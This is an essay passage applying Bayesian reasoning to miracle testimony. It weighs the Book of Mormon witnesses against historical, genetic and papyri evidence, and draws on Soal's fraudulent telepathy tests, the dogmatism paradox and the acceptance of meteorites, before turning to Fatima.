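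As a boy, Joseph Smith asked God which church was right. In 1830 he published the Book of Mormon. He said an angel had led him to plates buried in a hill in New York State, and that he had translated them by the power of God. In the book, a family leaves Jerusalem around 600 BC and sails to the Americas, where its descendants become two peoples, the Nephites and the Lamanites. After centuries of war the Lamanites destroy the Nephites, and the last Nephite prophet buries his people's history. Nobody can examine the plates today, and Smith said he had returned them to the angel.

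### The three and the eight

The first three witnesses were Oliver Cowdery, a teacher who had written down the translation as Smith dictated it, and two farmers, David Whitmer and Martin Harris. According to the Joseph Smith Papers' *Testimony of Three Witnesses, Late June 1829*, they asked to see the plates, and Smith dictated a revelation promising them a view "by your faith". Smith and the three men went into the woods and twice took turns praying aloud, but nothing happened. Harris left, thinking he was the obstacle. According to Smith's history, an angel then appeared in a bright light and turned over the leaves of the plates, while a voice declared that God's power had translated them. Smith then found Harris and prayed with him until they saw the same thing.

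A few days later Smith showed the plates to eight more men. Four were David Whitmer's brothers, one was his brother-in-law, and the others were Smith's father and two of Smith's brothers. Their statement doesn't mention an angel. They say that "the said Smith" showed them plates with "the appearance of gold", and that they handled the leaves and saw the engravings. The Joseph Smith Papers' *Testimony of Eight Witnesses, Late June 1829* compares the statement to a legal document. The earliest copies of both statements are in Cowdery's handwriting. David Whitmer later said that each of the three had signed the original, but nobody knows whether the eight did or who wrote their statement.

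The two statements support each other well, because a sceptic may need a separate explanation for each, or one that covers both. A shared vision might explain the angel, but it's a poor explanation of eight men turning metal pages. Home-made plates might explain the pages but not the angel.

Most of these men later fell out with Smith. Mormonr, a website on Latter-day Saint history, dates Cowdery's excommunication to 12 April 1838 and David Whitmer's to the next day. By the end of that year, all six surviving witnesses from outside Smith's family had left or drifted away from the church, though Cowdery and Harris eventually returned. Yet we have no record of any of the eleven taking back his testimony in his own words. *Evaluating the Book of Mormon Witnesses* (Harper, 2010) quotes David Whitmer insisting in 1887 that he had "never at any time denied that testimony".

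This is strong evidence against a conspiracy, since men who thought Smith had wronged them had strong reason to expose him. As with the apostles, it is weaker evidence against an honest mistake. Anderson (2005), in *Attempts to Redefine the Experience of the Eight Witnesses*, counts 42 occasions on which one of the eight restated his testimony, ten of which mention handling the plates. These restatements show that the men stood by their testimony, but they add much less evidence than new witnesses would.

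### What Harris said in Ohio

The main evidence that the witnesses saw the plates only in a vision comes from a letter that Stephen Burnett, a disillusioned former missionary, wrote in April 1838. Burnett had heard Harris tell a public meeting that he had never seen the plates with his natural eyes, "only in vision or imagination". Harris had also said that the eight witnesses never saw them and had hesitated to sign. This led Burnett to renounce the book in front of a congregation. Harris then said he knew the book was true. He said he had often lifted the plates in a box with a cloth over them, but had seen them only "as he saw a city through a mountain". He added that he would never have called the testimony of the eight false "if it had not been picked out of him".

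Harper discounts the letter as hearsay from a man who had lost his faith. Anderson thinks that leading questions had confused Harris and that Harris was now correcting himself. He takes the remark about the city and the mountain to refer to earlier occasions when a cloth covered the plates. Taves (2014), in *History and the Claims of Revelation*, suspects that Harris really thought the eight had seen the plates through the eyes of faith, and usually let people believe what they liked.

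Burnett was hostile, but he probably didn't invent the exchange, because he also reported Harris's protest, which hurt his own case. Harris could also have regretted his admission without thinking it false. Still, Harris wasn't one of the eight, and Hazard (2021), in *How Joseph Smith Encountered Printing Plates and Founded Mormonism*, finds no evidence that he ever said this again. So the letter is fairly good evidence about how Harris saw the plates, but rather poor evidence about the eight.

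Both sides rely on hearsay when it supports their case. The phrase "spiritual eyes" comes from other people's reports of what Harris said. FAIR's *"Eye of Faith" and "Spiritual Eye" statements by Martin Harris* counters with reports in which he says he saw the angel as surely as his listeners could see his hand, but the source for the hand comparison is a statement from 1943, 68 years after Harris died. Most of Anderson's ten reports of witnesses handling the plates are also second-hand.

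In 1839, after John Whitmer, one of the eight witnesses, had left the church, a Latter-day Saint named Theodore Turley challenged him about his testimony. Whitmer answered that he had handled the plates and that there were fine engravings on both sides. According to Turley, he also said that "a supernatural power" had shown them to him. Anderson puts the odds that Turley misquoted this at about 40 to 1, based on the number of other interviews with the eight. That calculation doesn't work, because a witness who doesn't mention a supernatural power in an interview hasn't denied one. Turley then asked why the translation was no longer true, and Whitmer replied that he couldn't read it and didn't know whether it was true. Whitmer thus affirmed the event claim while suspending judgment on the religion claim.

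### The case from history

Latter-day Saints can accept this distinction. A Patheos column defending the witnesses grants that their testimony doesn't by itself show that Nephites existed or that the plates were ancient. To assess those claims, we have to compare the book with other evidence about the past.

The Book of Mormon mentions horses, wheat, steel and chariots in the Americas long before Columbus. Horses died out there about 10,000 years ago, and the Spanish brought them back. Archaeologists have found plenty of horse bones from the Ice Age, so bones can survive, but they have found no generally accepted horse remains from Nephite times. The book also describes cities and battles with enormous casualties, yet archaeologists outside the church have identified no Nephite city or inscription.

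The Book of Mormon also quotes long stretches of Isaiah, largely in the wording of the King James Bible of 1611. Some of these passages come from chapters that most biblical scholars date to after 600 BC, by which time the family had supposedly left Jerusalem. David Wright argues in *American Apocrypha*, a collection of critical essays, that the Hebrew behind these passages shows that the book isn't a translation of an ancient document in the usual sense.

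Genetics is a further problem. According to Simon Southerton, a former Latter-day Saint bishop cited in Christianity Today, none of the nearly 7,500 Native Americans tested showed any link to ancient Israel, and more than 99% showed Asian heritage.

The Book of Abraham provides the most direct check on Smith as a translator. In 1835 he acquired some Egyptian papyri, and in 1842 he published a translation of what he said were the writings of Abraham. Scholars long assumed that fire had destroyed the papyri, but several fragments turned up in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, which gave them to the church in 1967. Egyptologists, including Latter-day Saints, read them as ordinary funerary texts from many centuries after Abraham's time. The texts don't mention Abraham. One fragment includes the original of a picture that Smith had published with explanations, and Egyptologists explain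 the picture quite differently.

### Which objections are strong?

An objection is strongest when it concerns the claim itself and people with no stake in the religion can check it. Anyone who learns Egyptian can check Smith's translation of the papyri. The papyri are only indirect evidence about the Book of Mormon, since Smith might have translated one text correctly and not the other, but they do bear on the ability that he said had produced both translations.

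Errors about the book's origin matter more than most. B. H. Roberts, a Latter-day Saint leader and historian, wrote in *New Witnesses for God* that God's whole work may be said "to stand or fall" with the book and how it came forth. The failure of the bank in Kirtland, Ohio, in 1837 helped turn many members against Smith, but it is a much weaker objection because a true prophet could still be bad at banking. It also matters little that John Whitmer reportedly placed the viewing in Smith's house while Smith's mother placed it in a grove, since honest people forget such details.

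General suspicion of Smith is also weak because it relies on guessing from his character, when we can use the papyri and the bones instead. He had hunted for buried treasure with the help of a stone, which does give us some reason to be wary of his story about buried gold.

An argument from missing evidence is only as strong as the search for that evidence. Critics used to list barley among the book's mistakes, until archaeologists found that people in North America had grown a native barley before Columbus. The book's mention of horses is a better objection, because archaeologists have dug at many sites where horse bones would be expected if the book were right.

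### A smaller America and a looser translation

Latter-day Saints have two main replies. The first is that the Nephites occupied a small area, perhaps a few hundred miles long in Central America, and lived among people who were already there. *Is Decrypting the Genetic Legacy of America's Indigenous Populations Key to the Historicity of the Book of Mormon?* explains that geneticists have trouble detecting a few outsiders who join a large population, so their failure to find Israelite DNA neither proves nor disproves the Book of Mormon.

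Defenders worked out the small area from the travelling times in the text, and some proposed it well before anyone tested Native American DNA, so the proposal isn't just an excuse. But the text also says that God kept the land from the knowledge of other nations, and Roberts equated the Lamanites with the American Indians. The church's introduction to the book called the Lamanites the "principal ancestors" of the American Indians until 2006, when the church changed the phrase to "among the ancestors".

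The second reply is that Smith didn't translate the way a linguist does. He may have received ideas and put them into words he knew, which would explain the King James English. "Horse" might stand for a tapir or a deer. On what Latter-day Saints call the catalyst theory, the papyri didn't contain Abraham's story but prompted God to reveal it. Others think the story was on a part of the papyri now lost, but that wouldn't account for Smith's explanation of the surviving picture. Smith's method gives the looser view of translation some support, since he often dictated while looking at a stone in his hat, with the plates under a cloth.

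Defending Smith against the papyri by saying that he translated loosely weakens the link between the witnesses' plates and the Book of Mormon. If he could sincerely "translate" a papyrus that said something else entirely, the existence of the plates is little evidence that the book was written on them. A loose translation also fits poorly with the account of David Whitmer, one of the witnesses, who said that the English words appeared to Smith beneath the characters, one character at a time.

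Some believers go further. According to Christianity Today, the anthropologist Thomas Murphy, then a church member, compared the book to inspirational fiction. A lack of evidence for horses in ancient America doesn't count against that view, but the view contradicts what the church teaches. In *Book of Mormon and DNA Studies* (2016), The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints affirms that three groups migrated from the Near East or West Asia.

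### What an added assumption costs

Let R be the claim that the book is real history, and A the added assumption that the settlers were a small group among many other people. The two together can't be more probable than R alone:

P(R and A) ≤ P(R)

But if R and A are both true, the missing DNA is less surprising. Suppose that, before hearing about the DNA, our undecided person gives the book a 10% chance of being real history. Then in 1,000 situations like hers, the book is real history in 100. Suppose the settlers were a small group in 20 of those 100 and the main ancestors of Native Americans in the other 80.

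If they were a small group, geneticists would find no trace of them half the time, which leaves 10 of the 20 situations. If they were the main ancestors, geneticists would find no trace only one time in 80, which leaves 1 of the 80. If the book isn't history, there is no trace to find, so all of the other 900 remain. Once geneticists report no trace, then, the book is real history in 11 of the remaining 911 situations, or about 1.2%.

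The table shows how the result depends on the 20%.

| Chance of a small group, if the book is history | Probability of the book after geneticists find no trace |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.14% |
| 20% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2.8% |
| 100% | 5.3% |

The reply does help, since it makes the book almost nine times as probable as it would be if a small group were ruled out. But the probability still falls a long way from 10%. A believer who says that the missing DNA is what we'd expect from a small group is counting only the 20 situations and ignoring the 80 that the evidence has almost eliminated. It's also not enough to say that DNA can't disprove the book, because evidence can make a claim much less probable without disproving it.

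The best way to improve the reply is to find reasons for A that don't come from the DNA. If the travelling times made a small group 50% likely instead of 20%, the book would be more than twice as probable.

Relying on several assumptions can make a defence much less probable. If the replies about DNA, horses and papyri each needed an independent assumption with a one in five chance of being true, all three would hold only one time in 125. However, assuming a looser translation can account for both the horses and the papyri, so the believer may need only two assumptions, which would both hold one time in 25.

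### Must a sceptic explain the plates?

A non-Mormon could accept most of what the eight witnesses said. The historian Dan Vogel suggests that Smith made the plates himself, probably out of tin, as a "pious fraud". Taves agrees that Smith probably made them but thinks he may have sincerely believed that God would turn his representation into the real plates. Hazard suggests that Smith found metal plates from the printing trade and took them for something sacred.

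Anderson objects that the eight witnesses worked with their hands and would have recognised a clumsy counterfeit. They included shoemakers, farmers and a tailor, so they could probably tell metal from painted wood. But none of them had an ancient metal book to compare the plates with, and they attested only to the "appearance" of gold and of ancient work.

The reported weight doesn't settle what the plates were made of either. People who lifted them guessed between 40 and 60 pounds. The plates reportedly measured about eight by six by six inches, and a solid block of gold that size would weigh about 200 pounds, while one of tin would weigh about 75. Loosely stacked tin leaves would fit the guesses well, but leaves of a light gold alloy might too.

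The angel is harder to explain. Smith had promised the three men a vision if they had enough faith, and they prayed until they had one, so expectation plausibly played a large part, but that leaves much of what happened to them unexplained. Believers don't have a complete account of the plates either. According to The Christian Century, Richard Bushman, a Latter-day Saint historian, ends his book on the plates by saying that their story "begins and ends in a puzzle".

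Our undecided person can reject the book without explaining how the witnesses came to testify. Suppose she thinks the testimony of all eleven is 1,000 times as probable if the book is true as if it is false. This is generous, because their shared faith in Smith could make their combined testimony much weaker evidence. Suppose she also thinks, after allowing for the believers' replies, that the historical evidence is 10,000 times as probable if the book is false as if it is true. Her odds that the book is true should then fall to a tenth of what they were. This calculation requires a rough idea of how likely such testimony was without real Nephite plates, but she can form one without knowing whether Smith made fake plates out of tin.

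### The same standard for other witnesses

If she is a Christian, or is thinking of becoming one, she has to be careful about why she discounts these men. John Corrill, an early convert who questioned the witnesses in person, wrote that believing them was "as consistent" as believing the New Testament, whose authors he had never seen. He had a point, since nobody can question the apostles.

Timothy and Lydia McGrew gave each of thirteen early Christians a factor of 1,000 for testifying to the resurrection in the face of death. If the eleven Mormon witnesses are given the same factor, their testimony favours the plates by 10^33. Not all of them faced death, but a mob whipped Hiram Page in 1833, and Smith's brother Hyrum, whom a mob killed in 1844, wrote that he had been determined "to die, rather than deny" what he had seen and handled. Hardly anyone outside the movement would accept a factor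 anywhere near that large. One reason to reject it is that the witnesses were relatives and friends who shared a faith, but a similar objection applies to the apostles, who knew one another well, and to James, who was Jesus's brother.

She may still judge the two cases differently. The disciples reportedly ate and talked with a man they had known for years, whereas Smith decided who could see the plates and when. A Christian can also argue that the New Testament has more historical support, since Jerusalem and Pontius Pilate certainly existed. These are fair reasons as long as she would accept the same kind of reasons if they favored Mormonism. If she dismisses Harris's testimony because it rested on a vision, she has to explain why she gives Paul's vision full weight.

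Latter-day Saints face the same demand over James Strang, who claimed to be Smith's successor after Smith's death. In 1845 four men signed a statement that they had dug up ancient brass plates where Strang told them to. Strang produced a translation, and even Harris followed him for a time. The main body of Latter-day Saints rejected Strang's plates. If they may do that without knowing exactly how the plates got into the ground, others may reject Smith's plates without a full explanation too.

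The demand also came up in the debate on Fatima in *A Clash of Titans*. Dustin Crummett suggested that the children there had imagined things much as the Mormon witnesses had. Ethan Muse replied that he believed the eight, who "just say they saw plates", but that the three might have been lying or misremembering. He said onlookers at Fatima had watched the children turn their eyes away as if from a dazzling light. This difference matters because it makes a later memory error less likely, but it does much less to rule out imagination at the time. The children also reportedly announced the end of the First World War a year too early, and Muse must count that against them if he counts the Book of Mormon's historical errors against Smith.

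## Rejecting a claim without explaining the event

Suppose our undecided person decides that the Book of Mormon isn't real history, and a Latter-day Saint asks her how eleven men came to say they had seen the plates. She says she doesn't know. He may well think she has no right to reject his explanation of the testimony when she has none of her own.

It is reasonable to ask someone who rejects a miracle claim to explain the event. Doctors and detectives choose the explanation that best fits the facts, and someone who offers none seems to have given them nothing to compare. In the debate in *A Clash of Titans*, Ethan Muse pressed Dustin Crummett on one detail of Fatima after another. Crummett admitted that he had no exact theory of what the crowd saw. He said there was plenty in the world he didn't understand, such as how lightning struck one man seven times, and he didn't think this puzzle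 was worth positing a miracle for.

Crummett's lack of an explanation doesn't show that there is no other explanation, which is what Muse needs. People who can't work out how a conjuring trick was done don't conclude that it was real magic.

Failing to find a natural cause is evidence against there being one, and its strength depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose experts with full access to an event would find its natural cause, if it had one, nine times out of ten. If they find nothing, the odds of a natural cause against a supernatural one should fall by a factor of ten. But if our undecided person is reading about the event a century later, she might find a natural cause only one time in ten, so her failure should lower those odds by a factor of only about 1.1.

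Scientists also reject explanations without having a better one. A column from the Vatican Observatory (2007) describes a meteorite from Mars with unusually pure magnetite crystals, like those that bacteria make on Earth. Hardly anyone believed that Martian bacteria had made them, "even in the absence of a convincing counter-hypothesis". Hume likewise rejected Queen Elizabeth's hypothetical return from the grave without working out how her court could have faked it.

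### Mrs Stewart's 37,100 guesses

In *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his probability textbook, the physicist E. T. Jaynes shows why this attitude can be rational. In the 1940s Samuel Soal, a mathematics lecturer in London, tested Gloria Stewart for telepathy. In Soal's usual set-up, one person knew which of five picture cards was the target, and the subject tried to guess it from the next room.

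By luck alone, Stewart should have been right a fifth of the time, or about 7,420 times in 37,100 guesses. Soal reported 9,410 correct guesses, which is 25.4%. That is a small advantage, but she kept it up for a very long time. The standard deviation for this many guesses is the square root of 37,100 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 77, so her score was 25.8 standard deviations above chance. It was about 10^136 times as probable if she really had a 25.4% chance of guessing each card as if she was guessing at random. (The bell curve, a common shortcut for such calculations, would exaggerate this factor more than a hundred million times.)

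Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal* gives slightly different totals. It reports that she made over 33,000 guesses and got 25% right, which is still more than 22 standard deviations above chance.

Jaynes put the prior probability of telepathy at about one in ten billion. A factor of 10^136 would easily overcome that, but he still didn't believe in Stewart's powers because he had other explanations in mind besides telepathy and luck. Someone might have made mistakes in the records, left out Stewart's bad days, or made up the whole experiment. Stewart might also have used a small mirror that nobody noticed. Jaynes calls all of these "deception", including the honest mistakes.

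Let T be telepathy, C chance, D deception and E the reported score. Then:

P(T given E) = [P(T) × P(E given T)] / [P(T) × P(E given T) + P(C) × P(E given C) + P(D) × P(E given D)]

Suppose deception has a prior of only 1 in 1,000, and that it would produce this score as easily as telepathy would.

| | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 99.9% | practically zero |
| Deception | 0.1% | 99.99999% |
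| Telepathy | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 million |

Jaynes says that such reports have "the opposite effect" to the one their authors want. This is slightly overstated, because in the example telepathy becomes a thousand times as probable as it was. But the probability of deception rises by the same factor, so deception remains ten million times as probable as telepathy.

More guesses would not have helped either. At Stewart's rate of success, every 272 guesses make chance about ten times less likely relative to telepathy. By roughly the 1,400th guess, the probability of telepathy has reached 99% of its maximum in this example, and the other 35,700 guesses add almost nothing. A shared cause of error limits the value of extra witnesses in the same way.

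Jaynes concludes that people who report marvels should work on making deception less likely, a lesson he learned from experience. He and a colleague, G. L. Bretthorst, developed a way of analysing signals that gave vastly better resolution than the usual method. Jaynes thinks other researchers would have believed them if they had claimed a 50% improvement, but the improvement was so much larger that people reasonably, though wrongly, suspected them of being charlatans. They gave away the computer programs so that doubters could test the method on their own data, and eventually it caught on.

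### What investigators found in Soal's records

Gretl Albert, who took part in one of Soal's sessions with another subject, Basil Shackleton, said she saw Soal altering figures on the score sheets. Her claim became known in 1960. In 1978 Betty Markwick found that Soal had reused long runs of digits in the target lists for Shackleton, sometimes with an extra digit inserted. These extra digits nearly always matched Shackleton's guesses, and *The ESP Experiments of Soal* reports that without them the scores fall to chance.

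Evidence about Stewart's own tests came later. According to Psi Encyclopedia, Markwick and the researcher Donald West began re-examining those records in 2000 and published their findings in 2018. Most of the score sheets and nearly all the guess sheets were later copies that Soal had made to replace the originals. Some of the witnesses' signatures were crude imitations, and on some sheets Soal had begun to write a date in the 1950s and corrected it to the 1940s. Soal's co-worker Frederick Bateman looked at one copy and said somebody had forged his signature. The encyclopedia belongs to the Society for Psychical Research, which had once elected Soal its president, so general hostility to telepathy research can't explain this verdict.

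A reader who rejected Stewart's telepathy in the 1950s was right, but would quite likely have been wrong about what produced the score. Anyone who explained the score by the mirror would have accused Stewart of cheating, when Stewart seems to have been a victim of Soal's fraud. Even now, Markwick can offer only a likely account of Soal's method, that he swapped in false guess sheets during the sessions.

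### Ruling out explanations one at a time

People who defend a miracle claim often try to rule out the natural explanations one by one, as the McGrews did for the resurrection. This can work, but ruling out only some of them makes much less progress than it seems to.

Suppose that, after Stewart's score, ten methods of deception are equally likely. Each then has a probability of about 10%, and telepathy has 1 in 10 million. Now a film turns up that proves there was no mirror. As with the missing kingdom, the remaining hypotheses share the lost probability in proportion. For any remaining hypothesis H, where M is the method ruled out:

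P(H given not-M) = P(H) / [1 − P(M)]

The probability of each of the nine other methods rises to about 11%, and that of telepathy rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 9 million. After eight more such discoveries, only one other method is left. Telepathy's defenders have won nine arguments in a row, but its probability is still only one in a million.

The probability of telepathy depends on how strongly the tenth argument counts against the last method. If the argument makes that method 100 times less likely, the probability of telepathy rises to about 1 in 10,000. If it rules the method out completely, telepathy becomes certain, provided that the list included every possibility.

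### The explanation nobody has thought of

Lists of possible explanations are rarely complete, so they should include an unspecified alternative, the hypothesis that the evidence has some explanation nobody has yet identified. If we leave it out, we can become certain that a marvel occurred just because we couldn't think of another explanation.

Nobody can say how probable the unspecified alternative makes the evidence. We can estimate how often nine friends would agree on a lie, but "something else happened" doesn't predict anything in particular. If our undecided person assumes that it makes the evidence quite likely, she can use it to dismiss any marvel, but if she gives it a likelihood of zero, she is claiming to have thought of every possible explanation.

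She can work out how likely such reports would need to be if the religion were false. Suppose the case against the religion has lowered its probability to one in a million, and that reports this good would appear one time in 100 if it were true. The probability that the religion is true and the reports appear is then one in 100 million. The religion will still be improbable if equally good reports that no one can explain would appear in many more than one in 100 million situations like hers even if it were false. She may be confident that they would without having a precise figure.

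If she started by giving the religion one chance in ten, the probability that something else happened would have to exceed one in 1,000. For a very impressive marvel, an unknown explanation would then be much harder to defend. How much she can rely on one therefore depends on the strength of her case against the religion.

She could look at comparable cases where she and the believer agree that the claim is false, to judge how often such reports turn up anyway. Soal's experiments are one example, and the marvels of religions they both reject may provide others.

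The blogger Scott Alexander discusses a similar problem in *Practically-A-Book Review*, about a public debate on the origin of COVID-19. One debater offered evidence that he valued at 10,000 to 1. His opponent replied that the chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument was surely higher than 1 in 10,000. Alexander agrees with the principle but warns against overdoing it. If you thought of a hundred reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow and, out of humility, gave each a 1% chance, you would put the chance of sunrise at only about 37%.

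The same opponent argued that very strong evidence on both sides of a question should be rare. Suppose our undecided person judges that a marvel favours a religion by 10,000 to 1 and that the historical evidence counts against it by 10,000 to 1. If both figures are right, an extraordinary coincidence has produced strong evidence for the wrong side. It may be more likely that she has misjudged something, so she should check both figures before multiplying them. But extraordinary coincidences do happen, because history contains an enormous number of events, and we hear about them because people pass on the most astonishing. Alexander mentions one that needs no conspiracy to explain it: John Adams and Thomas Jefferson both died on the fiftieth anniversary of the Declaration of Independence.

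### A UFO in Kansas

In the same review, Alexander imagines a debate about UFOs. The sceptic says it makes no sense for aliens to come all the way to Earth, circle a few fields in Kansas and leave no other evidence. The believer asks about John Smith of Topeka, an honest man who saw a UFO one afternoon in 2010. The sceptic suggests that Smith may have been drunk. The believer then produces phone records showing that Smith goes to a mosque on nearly every Islamic holy day, and argues that such a devout Muslim wouldn't drink.

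The believer has won that exchange but is hardly any closer to showing that aliens visited Kansas, because the sceptic's argument never depended on whether Smith drank. *A Clash of Titans* connects this passage to the discussion between Muse and Crummett, and finds Crummett's general objections more persuasive than Muse's detailed replies.

That seems reasonable if the general objection is strong. But "it makes no sense" can also mean that someone hasn't thought hard about the claim, and we know little about how aliens would behave. The sceptic needs to explain why the visit is so unlikely, and the explanation has to outweigh Smith's testimony.

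### Did aliens help Napoleon?

Alexander's other argument is about the kind of explanation religions offer. In *Why I'm Staying Out Of The Substack Religion Debate*, he imagines a society where people seriously debate whether aliens helped Napoleon. Alien help would explain how an obscure Corsican became emperor of France and won battles when heavily outnumbered. Advanced aliens could have hidden, which would explain why nobody saw them, and perhaps they wanted Napoleon to lose in the end.

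Alexander objects that the hypothesis "a powerful hidden being wanted exactly this to happen" fits every possible outcome. It even fits better than the true explanation, which usually leaves a few details unexplained. He therefore thinks we should penalise such hypotheses from the start, and that belief in God deserves the full penalty.

Suppose a hidden being exists and, for all we know, might equally well have wanted any of 10,000 outcomes. The likelihood of the outcome we observed is then 1 in 10,000. We can raise the likelihood to 1 by adding that the being wanted this particular outcome, but the expanded hypothesis has only a ten-thousandth of the original prior, so the penalty is the same.

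*A Clash of Titans*, which Alexander quotes, replies that God is a simple hypothesis because God is just a mind without limits, whereas we have to specify the particular powers and desires of conspirators and aliens. Similarly, a law that holds everywhere in space is simpler than one that fails in some random patch.

Alexander answers that removing limits means adding abilities. If removing limits made things simpler, a starship should be easier to build than a biplane, because it has fewer limits. He expects the theist to say that minds are more fundamental than aeroplanes, and replies that brain damage and drugs change how people think, which suggests that thinking depends on complicated machinery.

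The starship comparison isn't decisive, because a starship is complicated because of its parts, and theists deny that God has parts. The evidence about brains is more relevant, though it comes only from creatures with brains. But even perfect simplicity would only raise the prior probability that God exists. A believer would still need an independent reason to expect this particular event, such as a clear announcement beforehand.

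A sceptic who uses this argument must apply the same penalty to her own unspecified alternative, since an unknown natural cause can also fit any outcome. Alexander also admits that it's dangerous to dismiss ideas because they seem absurd. People who did that would have rejected aeroplanes in 1850 and nuclear weapons in 1900.

### Can she ignore evidence against what she knows?

Suppose she is so sure of her case that she says she knows the religion is false. The dogmatism paradox, which came up earlier with a towed car, seems to allow her to ignore every marvel from then on. Saul Kripke presented it in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) sets out the reasoning, which in her case would go like this:

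1. She knows that the religion is false.
2. She knows that, if it is false, any evidence for it is misleading.
3. So she knows that any evidence for it is misleading.
4. Above all, she wants to avoid losing a true belief or gaining a false one.
5. So she should decide now not to let any such evidence influence her.

The conclusion looks absurd, but the mistake is hard to find. Gilbert Harman's answer, which the towed car illustrated, was that new evidence can take away knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes*, most epistemologists accepted this. Roy Sorensen added that some knowledge is useless. Someone who knows that a religion is false may also know that if it is false, any evidence for it is misleading. But she can't use this conditional to dismiss strong new evidence, because once she has that evidence she no longer knows that the religion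 is false.

Kripke replied that he meant a decision made in advance. She could refuse to read anything about marvels, and then no evidence would ever threaten her knowledge. Bob Beddor objects that it's irrational to intend to do something you can foresee will be irrational.

Simpson (2024), in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, denies the third step. Elena knows that she has an exam tomorrow because her teacher said so. But if a trustworthy friend told her later today that the school had cancelled it, she would believe the friend. So she doesn't know, even now, that any evidence against the exam would be misleading. This seems the best answer, because ordinary knowledge leaves some chance that we are wrong, and we may discover the mistake through strong evidence.

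*Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* defends some dogmatism. If someone knows that a religion is false, and cares only about avoiding false beliefs and keeping true ones, she will stay right by ignoring evidence for it. But people who wrongly think they know something will adopt the same policy and keep their false beliefs. Members of rival religions, for example, often say they know that theirs is true, and they can't all be right.

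She doesn't have to investigate every marvel, though. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that gathering more evidence is the best policy on average if it takes negligible time and effort, but reading hundreds of pages of Portuguese documents takes a lot of both. She may leave them unread, as long as she doesn't then claim to have refuted them.

Weak evidence is a problem for Harman's answer, because a person should take it into account even when it leaves her knowledge intact. Suppose she puts the odds at a million to one that a coin is fair rather than two-headed. Seven heads in a row are 128 times as likely with a two-headed coin, so the odds that it is fair should fall to about 7,800 to one. She might still say she knows it's fair. But if she ignores that run and then two more like it, she will still put the odds at a million to one after 21 heads in a row, when the odds should be about two to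 one that the coin is two-headed.

### Stones from the sky

In the eighteenth century, many educated Europeans dismissed reports that stones fell from the sky. They had no good explanation of how stones could get up there, and the witnesses were often country people.

In 1769 the French Academy of Sciences received three "thunderstones" from independent sources, and its historian noticed that they were surprisingly alike. *A Missed Connection*, part of the sociologist Ron Westrum's study of the controversy, describes how the chemist Antoine Lavoisier and two colleagues analysed one of the stones and reported in 1772 that it had not fallen from the sky. They remarked that "true physicists" had always thought such stones very doubtful.

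Better testimony didn't help much at first. After a fireball exploded over Barbotan in southern France in 1790, the naturalist Jean de Saint-Amans asked for official statements, expecting none. *Alpha and Omega* recounts that he received a signed affidavit with depositions from 300 witnesses. His friend Pierre Bertholon published it as a lament, not as evidence that stones had fallen.

Four years later, the German physicist Ernst Chladni published a 63-page book arguing that such stones come from space and form fireballs as they fall to Earth (Marvin 2007, *Ernst Florens Friedrich Chladni (1756–1827) and the origins of modern meteorite research*). According to the American Museum of Natural History's *Ernst Chladni and Rocks from the Sky*, reactions ranged from scepticism to ridicule because people believed that space was empty.

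On 26 April 1803, a shower of stones fell on L'Aigle in Normandy, and the French government sent the physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate. Cambridge University Press' *Jean Baptiste Biot founder of the scientific study of meteorites* (2021) says he examined the local minerals, then took statements from a wide range of people, including coachmen and clergymen. He compared hundreds of the fallen stones with the native rock. Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* says hardly anyone accepted that meteorites had an extraterrestrial origin before L'Aigle, but nearly everyone did afterwards. Jaynes says even the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace changed his mind.

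Doubting a single story about a falling stone wasn't foolish, but it was a mistake to keep doubting in the same way once the evidence improved. Three stones from independent sources looked alike, which would be odd if the stories were just folklore, and 300 depositions should have made doubters consider whether the witnesses were right.

A believer can fairly cite meteorites, which experts once dismissed, against a sceptic who laughs at miracles. But stones kept falling and anyone could examine them, while nobody can repeat a one-off marvel from the past. The belief that space was empty also rested largely on ignorance, whereas a case against a religion may rest on positive evidence, such as the papyri that Joseph Smith mistranslated. Finally, we remember meteorites because the reports turned out to be true, and we rarely hear about the marvels that experts dismissed and that never happened.

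### What makes a refusal reasonable

A skeptic who rejects a religion without explaining the event offered as its miracle should still become less confident in that rejection. She can consider the religion improbable and still admit that the event strengthens the believer's case. If her confidence doesn't change at all, she is treating a low prior as if it were zero.

Her reasons for the low prior also must not depend on her decision to dismiss the marvel. The philosopher Rachel Fraser raises a similar worry about the physicist Robert Millikan, who measured the charge of the electron using tiny droplets and left out those whose results strayed too far from the value he thought plausible. This made his measurement look more precise. Fraser thinks this kind of reasoning is viciously circular, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that strong evidence can sometimes expose weaker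 evidence as misleading. A sceptic reasons in a circle if she rejects a marvel only because no marvel has ever survived investigation, and then counts it as one more that failed. She avoids this problem if her case rests on the religion's scripture having been forged.

A sceptic should be able to say what evidence would change her mind, preferably before anyone offers it. In Stewart's case, she could have asked for high scores in tests that Soal had no part in. Gaither Pratt tested Stewart in the United States and found only chance results, although by then Stewart had reportedly lost her powers. For a religion, the sceptic might name a clear prediction deposited with a lawyer, or the discovery of a city that she had thought its scripture invented. If the evidence meets her standard, she can check it for mistakes but shouldn't simply raise the standard.

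Finally, she has to consider the unexplained events together. In *The Mechanism of Conviction*, Westrum compares how scholars came to accept meteorites to how nerves pass on signals. A single impulse often goes no further unless another arrives soon afterwards. Similarly, reports that arrive years apart can fail to convince anyone, because people dismiss each one and forget it before the next.

Suppose she starts by giving the religion a probability of one in a million and meets a series of independent puzzles, each three times as probable if the religion is true as if it is false. One of them makes almost no difference. Ten of them raise the religion's probability to about 6%, and fifteen raise it to about 93%. But fifteen puzzles that supporters picked out of thousands would be much weaker evidence. She also has to count any new evidence against the religion and for its rivals.

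She can add up only the puzzles she hears about. *Meteorites and Other Anomalies* says that scientists often respond to reports from outsiders with mistrust and ridicule. If she laughs at the first person who tells her about a marvel, the next person may not mention theirs.

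## A worked case: the sun at Fatima in 1917

The event at Fatima is still unexplained. Nobody has found fraud there, as Markwick did in Soal's experiments, and it is too late to collect samples, as Biot did at L'Aigle. The case is therefore a good test of how far an unexplained event should change someone's mind about a religion.

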